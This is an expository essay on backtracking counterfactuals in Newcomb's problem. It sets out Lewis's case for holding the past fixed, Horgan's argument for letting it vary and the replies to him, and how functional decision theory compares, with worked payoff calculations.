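# Backtracking counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

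## Newcomb's problem and Lewis's case for holding the past fixed

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and aims. An agent faces two boxes. One is open and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this. Robert Nozick first published the puzzle in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about which choice is right.

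Much of the disagreement concerns counterfactual conditionals, which say what would be true if something else were true. Suppose an agent is about to take both boxes and will find the opaque one empty. If she had taken only the opaque box, she might still have found nothing, since it was already empty, or she might have found a million dollars, since the predictor would have foreseen her choice. The second answer relies on a backtracking counterfactual, which says that if the present were different, the past that led to it would have been different too. The philosopher David Lewis held that such conditionals should not guide a choice. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, argued for letting the past vary. Functional decision theory, a later proposal, has the agent ask what would follow if her decision function had a different output.

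### Two ways of counting the money

Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%, which is convenient for arithmetic. The payoffs are these:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by its expected payoff, weighting each possible payoff by its probability conditional on the act. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff under EDT whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

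Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about. It too uses probabilities that depend on the act, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it, it takes that dependence "to be causal rather than merely evidential". This leaves open how to write causal dependence into a formula. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, started from the thought that a person weighing a major decision asks, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. So they used the probabilities of counterfactuals:

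U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × V(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states S. The expression A □→ S means "if the agent did A, S would hold", and V is the value of doing A in state S.

In Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Gibbard and Harper reason that the money is either in the box or not before she chooses, so if the box is full, it would be full whichever act she performed. Both "if I took one box, it would be full" and "if I took both, it would be full" therefore get probability p. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is.

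An agent who is sure that she will take both boxes should set p at about 0.01. The formula then gives two-boxing a value of $11,000, just as EDT does. The theories disagree about one-boxing, the act she will not perform. Its value is $990,000 under EDT but $10,000 under the Gibbard–Harper formula, which holds the past fixed. Stalnaker (1980), whose suggestion the formula is based on, saw that an agent could accept both the causal advice and the predictor's record. After rationally taking both boxes, she should bet that she will not get the million.

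The causal calculation favours two-boxing because it gives the two counterfactuals the same probability. If the predictor would have been right either way, their probabilities differ, and the same formula favours one-boxing. So which choice the formula favours depends on how we interpret "if I took one box".

### Jim, Jack and the quarrel

Lewis's *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) gives the most influential account of how to read such sentences. It starts from an asymmetry in ordinary talk. It is plainly true that if Lewis were typing different words today, different words would be on the page tomorrow. People can be coaxed into saying whether yesterday would also have been different, but hardly any of their answers are clearly true.

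Lewis borrows an example of this coaxing from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud, and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, generous as usual, would help. Lewis thinks that someone who has followed this reasoning is right to accept its conclusion. The persuasion doesn't last, though. If we then ask whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask for help, we naturally assume again that the quarrel happened, and answer that he loses nothing because Jack would refuse.

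Lewis argues that counterfactuals are vague and that different contexts call for different ways of making them precise. A speaker may say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both at once. In most contexts people settle the vagueness by what Lewis calls the standard resolution, which keeps the past as it was until shortly before the supposed change. Under it, if Jim asked, he would somehow have overcome his pride despite the quarrel. Special contexts can call for a backtracking resolution. Offering a backtracking argument can create such a context, because cooperative listeners will shift to a reading that gives the speaker a chance of being right. Lewis notices that the grammar shifts too, from "there would have been no quarrel" to "there would have to have been no quarrel".

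Lewis therefore accepts that backtracking counterfactuals can be true in special contexts. He calls a conditional backtracking when it is true under the special resolution and false under the standard one. This concession makes his position easier to defend as an account of English, but a defense of two-boxing must then also show that a choice between boxes is not one of those special contexts.

### Nixon's button

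Lewis first considers building the asymmetry directly into the standard resolution. On this approach, we evaluate "if A were so at time t" by considering the worlds that match the actual one perfectly until shortly before t, differ during a brief transition no more than A requires, and obey the actual laws of nature afterwards. The transition is needed because the immediate past sometimes has to change a little for A to be true. Suppose that a match lay still, a foot from the striking surface, right up to t. If none of that past could change, striking the match at t would mean moving it a foot in no time at all. Lewis hopes that there are no definite facts about how the immediate past would differ, because a definite dependence of the recent past on the present would look uncomfortably like backward causation.

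Lewis thinks this method works well in everyday cases but rejects it as a general theory. It cannot handle suppositions about no particular time ("if kangaroos had no tails"), and it rules out time travel by assumption. He prefers an analysis based on similarity between possible worlds, in which a counterfactual is true, roughly, if its consequent holds in the worlds most like ours where its antecedent holds. The asymmetry of time should then follow from the right measure of similarity.

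Kit Fine raised a difficult case for this. Suppose that Nixon never pressed the nuclear button. It seems true that if he had, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world in which he presses it and the signal fails is far more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war. Lewis answers by comparing candidate worlds, assuming that the laws are deterministic and that the launch system works faultlessly.

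In the world that ought to count as closest, everything matches actual history until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain. This is a small miracle, a local violation of the actual laws that lets him press the button after an unchanged past. From then on, events follow the actual laws, and the missiles fly.

One rival world contains no miracle. Under deterministic laws, two worlds that obey the same laws match at all times or at none, so this world must differ from ours at every earlier time. Another rival has a second small miracle, which makes the signal vanish in the wire. This prevents the nuclear holocaust, but Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button, the click is still on the tape and the gin bottle is still emptier. In the last rival, a vast cover-up miracle removes all of these traces, including the light waves that left through the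 window, and the world matches actual history exactly from then on.

For the first of these worlds to come out closest, Lewis needs a ranking of what counts, in decreasing order of importance:

1. avoiding big, widespread and varied violations of law;
2. maximising the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly;
3. avoiding even small, local, simple violations of law;
4. approximate similarity of particular facts, which counts for little or nothing.

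The cover-up world fails on the top criterion. The lawful world avoids one small miracle but loses all of the perfectly matching past, which matters more under the ranking. The world with the vanishing signal needs an extra miracle to gain only approximate similarity.

None of these criteria mentions past or future. The asymmetry arises because, in worlds like ours, departing from actual history takes one small miracle, while rejoining it takes an enormous one, since every event leaves so many traces. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues from the dynamics of thermodynamically irreversible processes that Lewis's analysis fails to yield this asymmetry in many ordinary cases. A two-boxer could respond by returning to the recipe that simply stipulates a fixed past. It gives the same verdicts about boxes, but she would lose Lewis's explanation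 of why the past should be held fixed.

Lewis openly chooses his similarity ranking to fit the counterfactuals that people accept under the standard resolution. The ranking therefore makes the fixed-past reading precise, but it can't be an independent reason to adopt that reading when making a decision.

### Why the standard resolution, for this choice?

Suppose that the agent in fact takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. A small miracle just before the choice could have made her take only the opaque box. So could a small miracle a week earlier, before the forecast, that gave her a one-boxer's temperament. Each of these worlds contains one small miracle, but the one with the later miracle matches the actual world perfectly for an extra week, so it is closer. In that world the predictor has already forecast two-boxing, the box is empty, and she gets nothing. The transition period,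 in which the two worlds diverge before the choice, doesn't change this result provided that the forecast came well before the choice. Whether an agent who believes in determinism can coherently suppose such a miracle is a separate problem.

Dorst objects that this makes the predictor oddly fragile. He argues that its accuracy is meaningful only if it predicts correctly in nearly all nearby possible worlds, and that "if I took one box, the million would be there" is then true and "if I took both, the million would be there" is false. With a predictor that is perfect in this sense, the Gibbard–Harper formula gives one-boxing $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. He doubts that anyone could trust the predictor in the actual world while believing that it often errs in nearby ones, but he admits that his case rests mostly on intuition. One reply is that, on Lewis's ranking, the world that matters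 for the counterfactual is one where a miracle occurs after the forecast, and a good record with agents whose choices involve no miracle is no reason to expect success there. Dorst's argument works only with a different measure of closeness, and the choice of measure is what is in dispute.

He also argues against defining causal independence by counterfactuals at all. If he went to the zoo today, then a year ago he was a year away from going to the zoo. That fact about last year varies with his choice, though he does not cause it. But Lewis had limited his claim to statements *entirely* about the times in question. The zoo statement is partly about today, unlike the statement that a box held a million dollars yesterday.

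*Two-boxing is irrational*, which opposes the causal view, doubts that English conditionals work as two-boxers need. For example, a man obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper also grants that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate which conditional their formula uses. That seems right, so the question is why an agent should care about the stipulated conditional, whatever English conditionals mean.

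Lewis gave his reasons in two papers of 1981. In the longer one, on causal decision theory, he holds that a choice should be based on what does and does not depend causally on the act, and that backtracking conditionals misrepresent this dependence. In his example, Lewis is convinced that stroking his cat, Bruce, has no influence on purring, but he strokes Bruce only when he is in a mood that sets Bruce purring softly by "emotional telepathy". "If I stroked Bruce, he would purr" is then true in the backtracking sense, even though the stroking would not cause the purring. The reasoning goes from the act back to its cause and then forward to another effect of that cause, as does the inference from one-boxing to a full box.

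Lewis also objected that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Suppose that accepting a small good would be evidence of a great evil already on its way, but would not cause it. EDT favours declining the good, which spares the agent the bad news but does not prevent the evil. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that EDT has this fault but deny that Newcomb's problem demonstrates it. Other theories, including functional decision theory, also favour one-boxing there, so an agent can one-box for reasons other than getting good news.

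In the shorter paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis says that two-boxers are persuaded only by normal counterfactuals and not by backtracking ones. Whether or not the million is waiting, they cannot choose whether to take it. They can decide only whether to add the thousand. One-boxers taunt them by asking why, if two-boxers are so smart, they end up with thousands while one-boxers have millions. Lewis replies that nobody ever offered two-boxers the million. Their box was empty when they reached it, because the predictor had set the riches aside for people it expected to choose irrationally. He says that such a predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, using that word to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the money.

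Lewis does not think that this ought to convince a one-boxer. He also shows that two-boxers cannot reply that the same misfortune might befall one-boxers, because no predictor can pre-reward the choice that is irrational by EDT. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave the million only for people it expects to make that choice. If the irrational choice were one-boxing, the announcement would make one-boxing excellent news, and so rational by EDT. If it were two-boxing, the announcement would make two-boxing even better news, and so also rational. If the choices were tied, the predictor would never leave the million, and the visible $1,000 would break the tie. Every case leads to a contradiction, and Lewis concludes, "So it's a standoff". The blog post *Poor one-boxers* tries to get around this result with an endless line of copies of one agent, in which one copy's decision to take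 both boxes affects what the next receives. It suggests that this at least comes close to a set-up in which the two-boxers are the rich ones.

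## Horgan's case for letting the past vary, and the replies

Lewis granted that special contexts can call for backtracking, but he denied that Newcomb's problem is one of them. In his 1981 paper, Terence Horgan argued that it is. He tried to show that an agent facing the predictor has a practical reason to let the past vary, while a two-boxer has no comparable reason to hold it fixed. Four years later he still leaned towards one-boxing, but no longer thought his argument could settle the dispute.

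### The argument from near certainty

Suppose an agent takes only the opaque box and finds the million. On Lewis's ranking, the closest world where she takes both boxes shares her actual past until just before the choice, so the million is still there and she gets $1,001,000. Horgan gives the predictor's accuracy priority over a perfect match with the actual past. On his ranking, the closest world is one where the predictor foresaw that she would take both boxes and left the opaque one empty, so the past is slightly different and she gets $1,000.

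Horgan also needs a reason to prefer this ranking. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Counterfactuals are vague, so an agent who wants to use them in a decision must settle which reading suits that purpose.
2. This agent is virtually certain that the predictor has got her choice right, and she is certain of it before she has any view about what she will choose.
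3. Worlds where the predictor errs are therefore almost certainly not actual, and she should ignore them when deciding.
4. So the two-boxing world that matters to her is one where the opaque box is empty, and the one-boxing world that matters is one where it is full.

Two-boxers rely on their own principle, that the agent would either get $1,001,000 with both boxes and $1,000,000 with one, or get $1,000 with both and nothing with one. But this is true only if the past is held fixed, so it can't be a reason for holding the past fixed. Horgan thought his own premise, which concerns only what the agent is sure of, avoided this problem.

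*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) explains what a one-boxer means by "if she had picked two boxes, the opaque box would be empty": in the closest world where she picks two, the predictor predicted that and put nothing inside. The one-boxer is comparing two worlds, so none of this implies that the choice causes any change in the past, including what is in the boxes.

### The same formula with a different "would"

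Step 3 runs into a problem if the predictor errs once in a hundred. The agent knows about this risk, so it is more careful to keep the predictor's reliability the same across worlds than to ignore the worlds where it errs. Ignoring them would make one-boxing worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, as in Dorst's calculation for a perfect predictor. With reliability held fixed, "If I took one box, the million would be there" has a probability of 0.99, and "If I took both, the million would be there" has a probability of 0.01. The Gibbard–Harper formula then makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The rule is unchanged, but "would" has a different meaning, an ambiguity that *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) also notes.

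These are also EDT's figures, which raises the suspicion that Horgan has brought in EDT under another name. In an example of Nozick's, a man knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom had a fatal hereditary disease that also gives people a taste for study. The son is choosing between graduate school, which he values at 100 if he is healthy and −20 if he is not, and baseball, which he values at 95 if he is healthy and −25 if he is not. Graduate school is better by 5 either way, but choosing it would be evidence that he has the disease, so EDT may advise baseball. Nozick called that advice "perfectly wild". Yet if a strong enough link between a choice and its background lets the past vary, the son could reason that he would have had a different father if he played baseball.

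One-boxers can try to separate the cases with the tickle defence, which *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) presents in Arif Ahmed's words. It was devised for cases where a hidden predisposition affects a choice only through a felt urge. On this defence, the disease affects the son's choice only by making him like the idea of studying. He already knows that he likes it, so going on to study gives him no further evidence about his father. Newcomb's problem is different if the predictor has already allowed for everything the agent can notice about herself, because she can then examine herself and still be nearly certain of the prediction.

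### Levi on what "reliable" means

Isaac Levi challenged the near certainty itself. A "reliable" predictor could mean that most people *predicted* to take both boxes do take both, or that most people who *take* both boxes were predicted to. Horgan needs the second meaning, and Levi held that the usual statement of the problem guarantees only the first.

An invented record of 1,000 players shows the difference:

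| | Took both boxes | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to take both (10 people) | 9 | 1 |
| Predicted to take one (990 people) | 99 | 891 |

Predictions of one-boxing and predictions of two-boxing are each correct 90% of the time. But of the 108 people who took both boxes, the predictor foresaw only 9, and the other 99 received $1,001,000 each. An agent who knows this record can't be nearly certain that she would get $1,000 if she took both boxes.

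One-boxers still do better here on average, with about $998,900 against $917,700, because the few players who find an empty box are mostly two-boxers. But two-boxers do better if the predictor expects 10 people to take both boxes and 99,990 to take one, and is again right 90% of the time in each group. Two-boxers then average about $1,000,100 and one-boxers about $999,990. So the accuracy of the predictions does not determine the best choice, even for someone who goes by the evidence alone. Levi concluded that the problem as stated leaves out something an agent needs to know, and this earned him the label "no-boxer".

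Horgan conceded the point about probability but stipulated that, in what he called "Newcomb's problem", nearly everyone who took both boxes in the past received $1,000, nearly everyone who took one received $1,000,000, and the agent knows this. Without these conditions, he said, the puzzle doesn't produce the conflict that made it interesting. Richmond Campbell objected that so much added structure stops the problem from testing a principle of choice, because people will apply the principle they already hold.

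Craig replies that the stipulation adds little, since Nozick's original text already supposes that all the earlier one-boxers got the million and all the "shrewdies" who took both boxes ended up with $1,000. This seems right. The stipulation also does not prejudge the answer, because Lewis accepts that two-boxers will almost certainly find the opaque box empty and still takes both.

### Eells's charge of circularity

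Ellery Eells disputed the claim that Horgan's premise is free of counterfactuals. Horgan says the agent is certain of a correct prediction *independently* of what she believes about her choice. Eells took this to mean the prediction would be correct whichever act she performed. That is a backtracking counterfactual, so the argument would assume the reading it was meant to support.

Horgan replied that Eells had mistaken the kind of independence involved. The agent infers from premises about the predictor and its record that she will very probably either take one box and find the million or take both and get $1,000. None of these premises is about how likely she is to do either. The independence concerns what her evidence includes, which she can describe without saying what would happen if she acted differently.

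That clears Horgan's argument of circularity, but it isn't enough to justify one-boxing. A sailor can be sure, before she looks, that her barometer will match the weather. She does not infer that she could clear the sky by pushing the needle to "fair", because her confidence covers only readings that the weather itself produces. Horgan's agent needs confidence that also covers choices made after her current reasoning. The problem arguably gives her that. Even so, a two-boxer can agree that the prediction *will* match the agent's choice and still deny that the box's contents *would* have been different if she had chosen differently.

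Eells also offered two-boxers their own reading, the causal resolution, which he called the C-resolution. On this reading, the closest world where the agent performs an act can differ from the actual world only in the effects of that act. One-boxing could then change what is in the opaque box only by backward causation, so two-boxing is the better choice. Horgan replied that this merely proposes another way to rank worlds, without a further reason to adopt it, and Craig asks why counterfactual dependence must be causal. The requirement also seems too strict for Lewis's purposes. In his story about Nixon, the extra neurons fire before the button goes down, so their firing is a cause of the pressing, not an effect. Taken literally, the causal resolution would rule out the small miracle that Lewis uses to keep the past fixed.

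### Why Horgan called it a stalemate

By 1985 Horgan had come to see the dispute as a "hopeless stalemate". He had asked two-boxers to defend holding the past fixed without relying on counterfactuals, but he now accepted that they could consistently refuse. A two-boxer can say that she holds the past fixed because, whatever is in the box, she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If Horgan objects that this amounts to saying that she ought to take both, she can agree and add that both statements are true. Horgan could find no neutral principle that obliged her to give a different kind of reason.

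Craig thinks that Horgan gave up too easily, because a dispute over how to read counterfactuals can't be settled by assuming one reading. Craig's main interest is theological (he wants to show that God can foreknow free actions), but his objection doesn't depend on that. It assumes that a basic principle of choice needs independent support, and a two-boxer may reasonably ask what independent support one-boxing ultimately has.

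Horgan met the same impasse when he moved from counterfactuals to the agent's powers, where "power" turned out to be as ambiguous as "would". Suppose that the predictor is perfect. A two-boxer reasons that if the opaque box is full, the agent has the power to get either $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it is empty, either $1,000 or nothing. In either case, she gets the better outcome by taking both boxes. A one-boxer reasons that because the agent knows her choice will match the prediction, she has the power to perform either act but not to prove the predictor wrong. The outcomes within her power are then $1,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one.

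Horgan's last example was more frightening. A hungry prisoner is due to be executed tomorrow. The first box holds a delicious meal. If a perfect predictor foresaw that the prisoner would take only the second box, that box holds a note that will set the prisoner free; otherwise it is empty. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would reluctantly leave the meal and complain afterwards that they had irrationally missed it. thiagovscoelho objects that frightening stakes can make a wrong choice more excusable without making it right. The example is better evidence about what people would do than about what they should do, but if two-boxers would abandon their own theory when facing execution, they need to explain why.

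### Act-independent knowledge

In a 2015 essay, Horgan dropped the counterfactuals and kept the premise about what the agent knows. He called this knowledge act-independent because it does not rest on any evidence about which act the agent will perform. If the predictor is perfect, she knows in this way that she will act as predicted. If the predictor is merely excellent, she knows that she is extremely likely to do so.

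A payoff table that Craig takes from Ferejohn shows how much this premise can do. The columns now say whether the prediction is correct, instead of what it is:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act is better in both columns, so two-boxing no longer dominates. If the agent gives the first column a probability of 0.99 whatever she is going to do, the expected values are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, this time calculated without counterfactuals. Two-boxers will object that the columns treat the accuracy of the forecast as settled, when it depends causally on her choice. If the predictor has forecast two-boxing, for example, she makes the forecast correct by taking both boxes and incorrect by taking one. They will also object that the table leaves out the contents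 of the opaque box, which are already settled.

Horgan concluded that an agent *may* rationally disregard the cases where the prediction is wrong, but he could not show that she *must*. He called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between two principles that are both part of being rational. One is to maximise expected utility, and the other is to take an option that is better whatever the state of the world. In *Essays on Paradoxes*, he traces the puzzle to this conflict within our ordinary concept of practical rationality. He remained a one-boxer because he expected to regret something either way, and he preferred regretting the lost $1,000 to regretting that he was the kind of person the predictor expects to take both boxes.

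thiagovscoelho denies that act-independent knowledge of this sort is possible. To know that the act and the prediction will match, the blogger argues, an agent must know both, or else know of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has no decision to make, and if it leaves her deliberation free to settle the matter, she can't know in advance that the two will match. The second half of this dilemma is weak. A predictor might succeed precisely by foreseeing how people deliberate, and a long record of success would be evidence that it does.

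### Accepting the counterfactuals, rejecting the choice

John Martin Fischer denied what both sides have assumed so far, that settling the dispute over counterfactuals also settles how many boxes to take. He claimed that a two-boxer can accept that the opaque box would have been empty if she had taken both and full if she had taken one, and still take both because that choice dominates. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, finds the argument ingenious but unsuccessful. Fischer responded in 2001 that the actual past constrains our free choices. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, reply that his reasoning still requires the choice to be independent of the prediction.

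Fischer's position has an awkward consequence. His two-boxer takes both boxes while agreeing that she would have been far richer if she had taken only one. She has to say that this is irrelevant to her choice because it would have required a different past, which she cannot bring about.

Michael Dummett also separated the question of which counterfactuals we may assert from the question of what to choose, but he favored taking one box. Once he has taken one box, he says, the rules of English may entitle him to assert that he would have had more if he had taken both, but he regards that as a fact about how we use counterfactuals. He argues that before choosing, he would be a fool to ignore the high probability that he will get only the smaller sum if he takes both boxes.

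*Two-boxing is irrational* argues on similar grounds. It imagines a businessman whose only aim is to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He believes the rival would have made a million, so he now aims to make more than a million, a plainer aim that he can state without "would". This rules out an easy deal worth $900,000 but gives him no reason to prefer three million to two. The paper's principle is that an aim containing "would" can justify an act only by producing a plainer aim of this kind. A committed two-boxer wants more than she would get by taking one box. She believes the opaque box is empty, so her plainer aim is to get more than nothing. But she must admit that she will almost certainly achieve that if she takes one box, too. She can escape the argument only by rejecting the principle, and she has some motive to do so, since it is natural to describe choosing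 well as comparing an act with what its alternatives would have yielded.

### Psychological coherence

Viger and colleagues side with Horgan in the original dispute and defend the backtracking counterfactuals themselves. They assume that the predictor's success is no accident, so there must be signs of what a player will choose, even if she can't see them and changes her mind several times. Her earlier psychological state causes both her choice and, through the predictor, the contents of the box. They add that a rational person's beliefs, aims and decisions cohere over time. Lewis's small miracle would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last instant, and they hold that her choice would then be irrational because it conflicts with her history. For her to take both boxes rationally, her history would have to be different, and the predictor would have detected the difference.

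They compare the choice to a golf swing. The follow-through begins after the ball has gone, yet golfers can't hit well without one, because they can't perform the parts of a swing separately. An injured golfer who plans to stop short, reasoning that once the ball is in the air following through can only hurt her shoulder, will keep hitting bad shots.

The comparison works well against a plan to look like a one-boxer and then switch, because the predictor can detect signs of such a plan. It works less well at the moment of choice. A causal decision theorist accepts that having been a one-boxer when the predictor examined her is an advantage, but she wants to know what to do now. Coherence alone doesn't answer that, since a longtime believer in two-boxing acts in character when she takes both boxes. A sudden change of mind can also be rational, for example when someone has just heard a good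 argument.

In their best example, the contestant falls ill just before the show, and a friend whom the predictor has never examined takes her place. Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes. By standard causal reasoning, the contestant should take both boxes for the same reason, as if the prediction had nothing to do with either of them. Anyone who feels that the two are in different positions has some sympathy with Horgan's view.

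Gibbard and Harper proposed a harder test, in which the player looks inside the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Viger and colleagues call this set-up incoherent. A contrary player could take both boxes if she saw the million and only the opaque box if she saw it was empty, so the predictor could never be right about her. Craig, whose predictor is God, keeps the backtracking counterfactual even here. In his view, a one-boxer looking at the million would know that if he took both boxes, the million would turn out to have been a hallucination. With an ordinary predictor, a player who sees the million and finds herself reaching for both boxes has better reason to conclude that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes. She would then no longer have the near certainty that Horgan's argument depends on.

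## Functional decision theory: varying the output of the decision function

Horgan let the past vary because his agent is nearly certain that the predictor got her choice right. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, also let it vary, but because they think the prediction and the choice depend on the same reasoning. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. A good predictor works out what this function will return. So the agent should compare what would follow if the function returned "one box" with what would follow if it returned "both boxes", and choose the better output, which in Newcomb's problem is "one box".

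The paper doesn't cite Horgan or use the word "backtracking". It names other forerunners, including the philosophers David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, makes the link to Horgan in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He remarks that a very reliable predictor can make available Horgan's backtracking reading, on which a one-boxer would find the million.

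### Two calculators

If two calculators on opposite sides of the world both compute 6288 + 1048, someone who sees 7336 on one can be confident that the other shows 7336 too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe copying a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. A coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

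The predictor has a model of the agent, so its forecast depends on her decision function much as the second calculator's display depends on arithmetic. An imperfect model weakens this dependence but doesn't remove it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, say that such systems match for logical rather than causal reasons. A draft of the paper makes the stronger claim that if an agent's psychological twin is making the same choice in another room, the agent controls her own algorithm and therefore her twin's.

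The rule for choosing is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here x is what the agent has observed, P is her probability distribution, and G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. V is the value of the outcome, and E is its expected value. The letter a stands for any act open to her, and argmax picks the act with the highest expected value. The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it in G, and leaves the rest unchanged.

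FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the equation. On the left, it is the act that the rule selects. On the right, it is a variable in the agent's model that stands for her function's output, and she can try different values for it before she knows the true one. In Pearl's version of CDT, she sets her physical act instead, with do(Act = a).

### Three operations on one graph

In a simple model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's background, such as her upbringing and temperament, determines what her decision function returns. That output determines her act and, 99% of the time, the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box.

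- background → function's output → act
- function's output → prediction → opaque box

Each approach represents the agent acting differently by changing a different part of the graph. In the table, p is the agent's credence that the box is full.

| | What changes first | Chance of a full box if she takes one | Chance of a full box if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act alone | p | p |
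| Backtracking | The background | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| FDT | The function's output | 0.99 | 0.01 |

CDT cuts the arrow leading into the act, so the prediction stays as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this makes the agent imagine a perfect predictor making a mistake. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 thinks he would have got nothing by taking one box, but that could happen only if the predictor had been wrong about him. They compare his reasoning to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

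Schwarz replies that CDT requires nothing impossible. When we suppose that the agent takes one box, we can also suppose that her decision function returned that choice. This answers the comparison with the calculator, but the opaque box is still empty in the supposed case, so the predictor was wrong. Lewis would accept that error, since his small miracle happens after the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that such suppositions can lead an agent to choose badly. In their version of the Death in Damascus puzzle, Death has perfectly predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. For $1, she can buy a coin whose flips Death can't predict, which would give her a 50% chance of escaping. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she calculates that one of the cities already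 gives her at least a 50% chance. She therefore declines the coin, although she knows that she will die without it. Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would deny that their theory goes wrong in cases like this.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives a formal account of backtracking. In a deterministic model, an event can differ only if the laws or the background conditions differ. Pearl's "do" changes a law and keeps the background, so it is formally similar to Lewis's small miracle. Backtracking keeps all the laws and changes the background, favoring small changes.

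In their example, Y is the sum of X and a background term, and Z is the sum of X, Y and another background term. The actual values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. If Y had been 3, then on Pearl's method X would still have been 1 and Z would have been 3. Backtracking allows several answers. If Y's own background term accounts for the whole change, Z is again 3. If X accounts for it, Z is 4, and if each accounts for half, Z is 3.5. To choose among these answers, or average them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability for each alternative background given the actual one, but they leave open what those probabilities should be.

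In the model of Newcomb's problem, a different act requires a different output from the function, so the prediction changes as well. But if we add a small chance that a last-moment twitch alters the act, a backtracker could attribute the different act to the twitch and leave the contents of the box unchanged. Lewis and Horgan disagreed about whether to hold the contents fixed, and the formal account doesn't settle the question.

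### Where backtracking and FDT part

FDT gives the same figures as backtracking here, but unlike backtracking, it leaves the causes of the decision function unchanged. The difference matters in the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. To keep the parallel with Newcomb's problem exact, we assume that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does.

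An agent who backtracks all the way to the lesion reasons that if she refrained, she would not have it. Refraining is then worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same as one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Under FDT, she varies the output of her decision function and holds the lesion fixed, so her chance of cancer is the same either way and she should smoke.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that backtracking counterfactuals can't distinguish X causing Y from a common cause producing both. An agent who relied on them alone would therefore make the same decision about smoking in the lesion case as she would if smoking caused cancer. Horgan could avoid this by giving priority only to the accuracy of predictors, but he would then need a reason to treat predictors differently from lesions. The reason Yudkowsky and Soares offer is that a predictor models the agent's decision and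 a lesion doesn't.

They don't rely much on this case, though. They call it "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. The lesion works by changing what the agent likes, so she has to choose without knowing her own desires. And if everyone decided as EDT is supposed to recommend here, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation.

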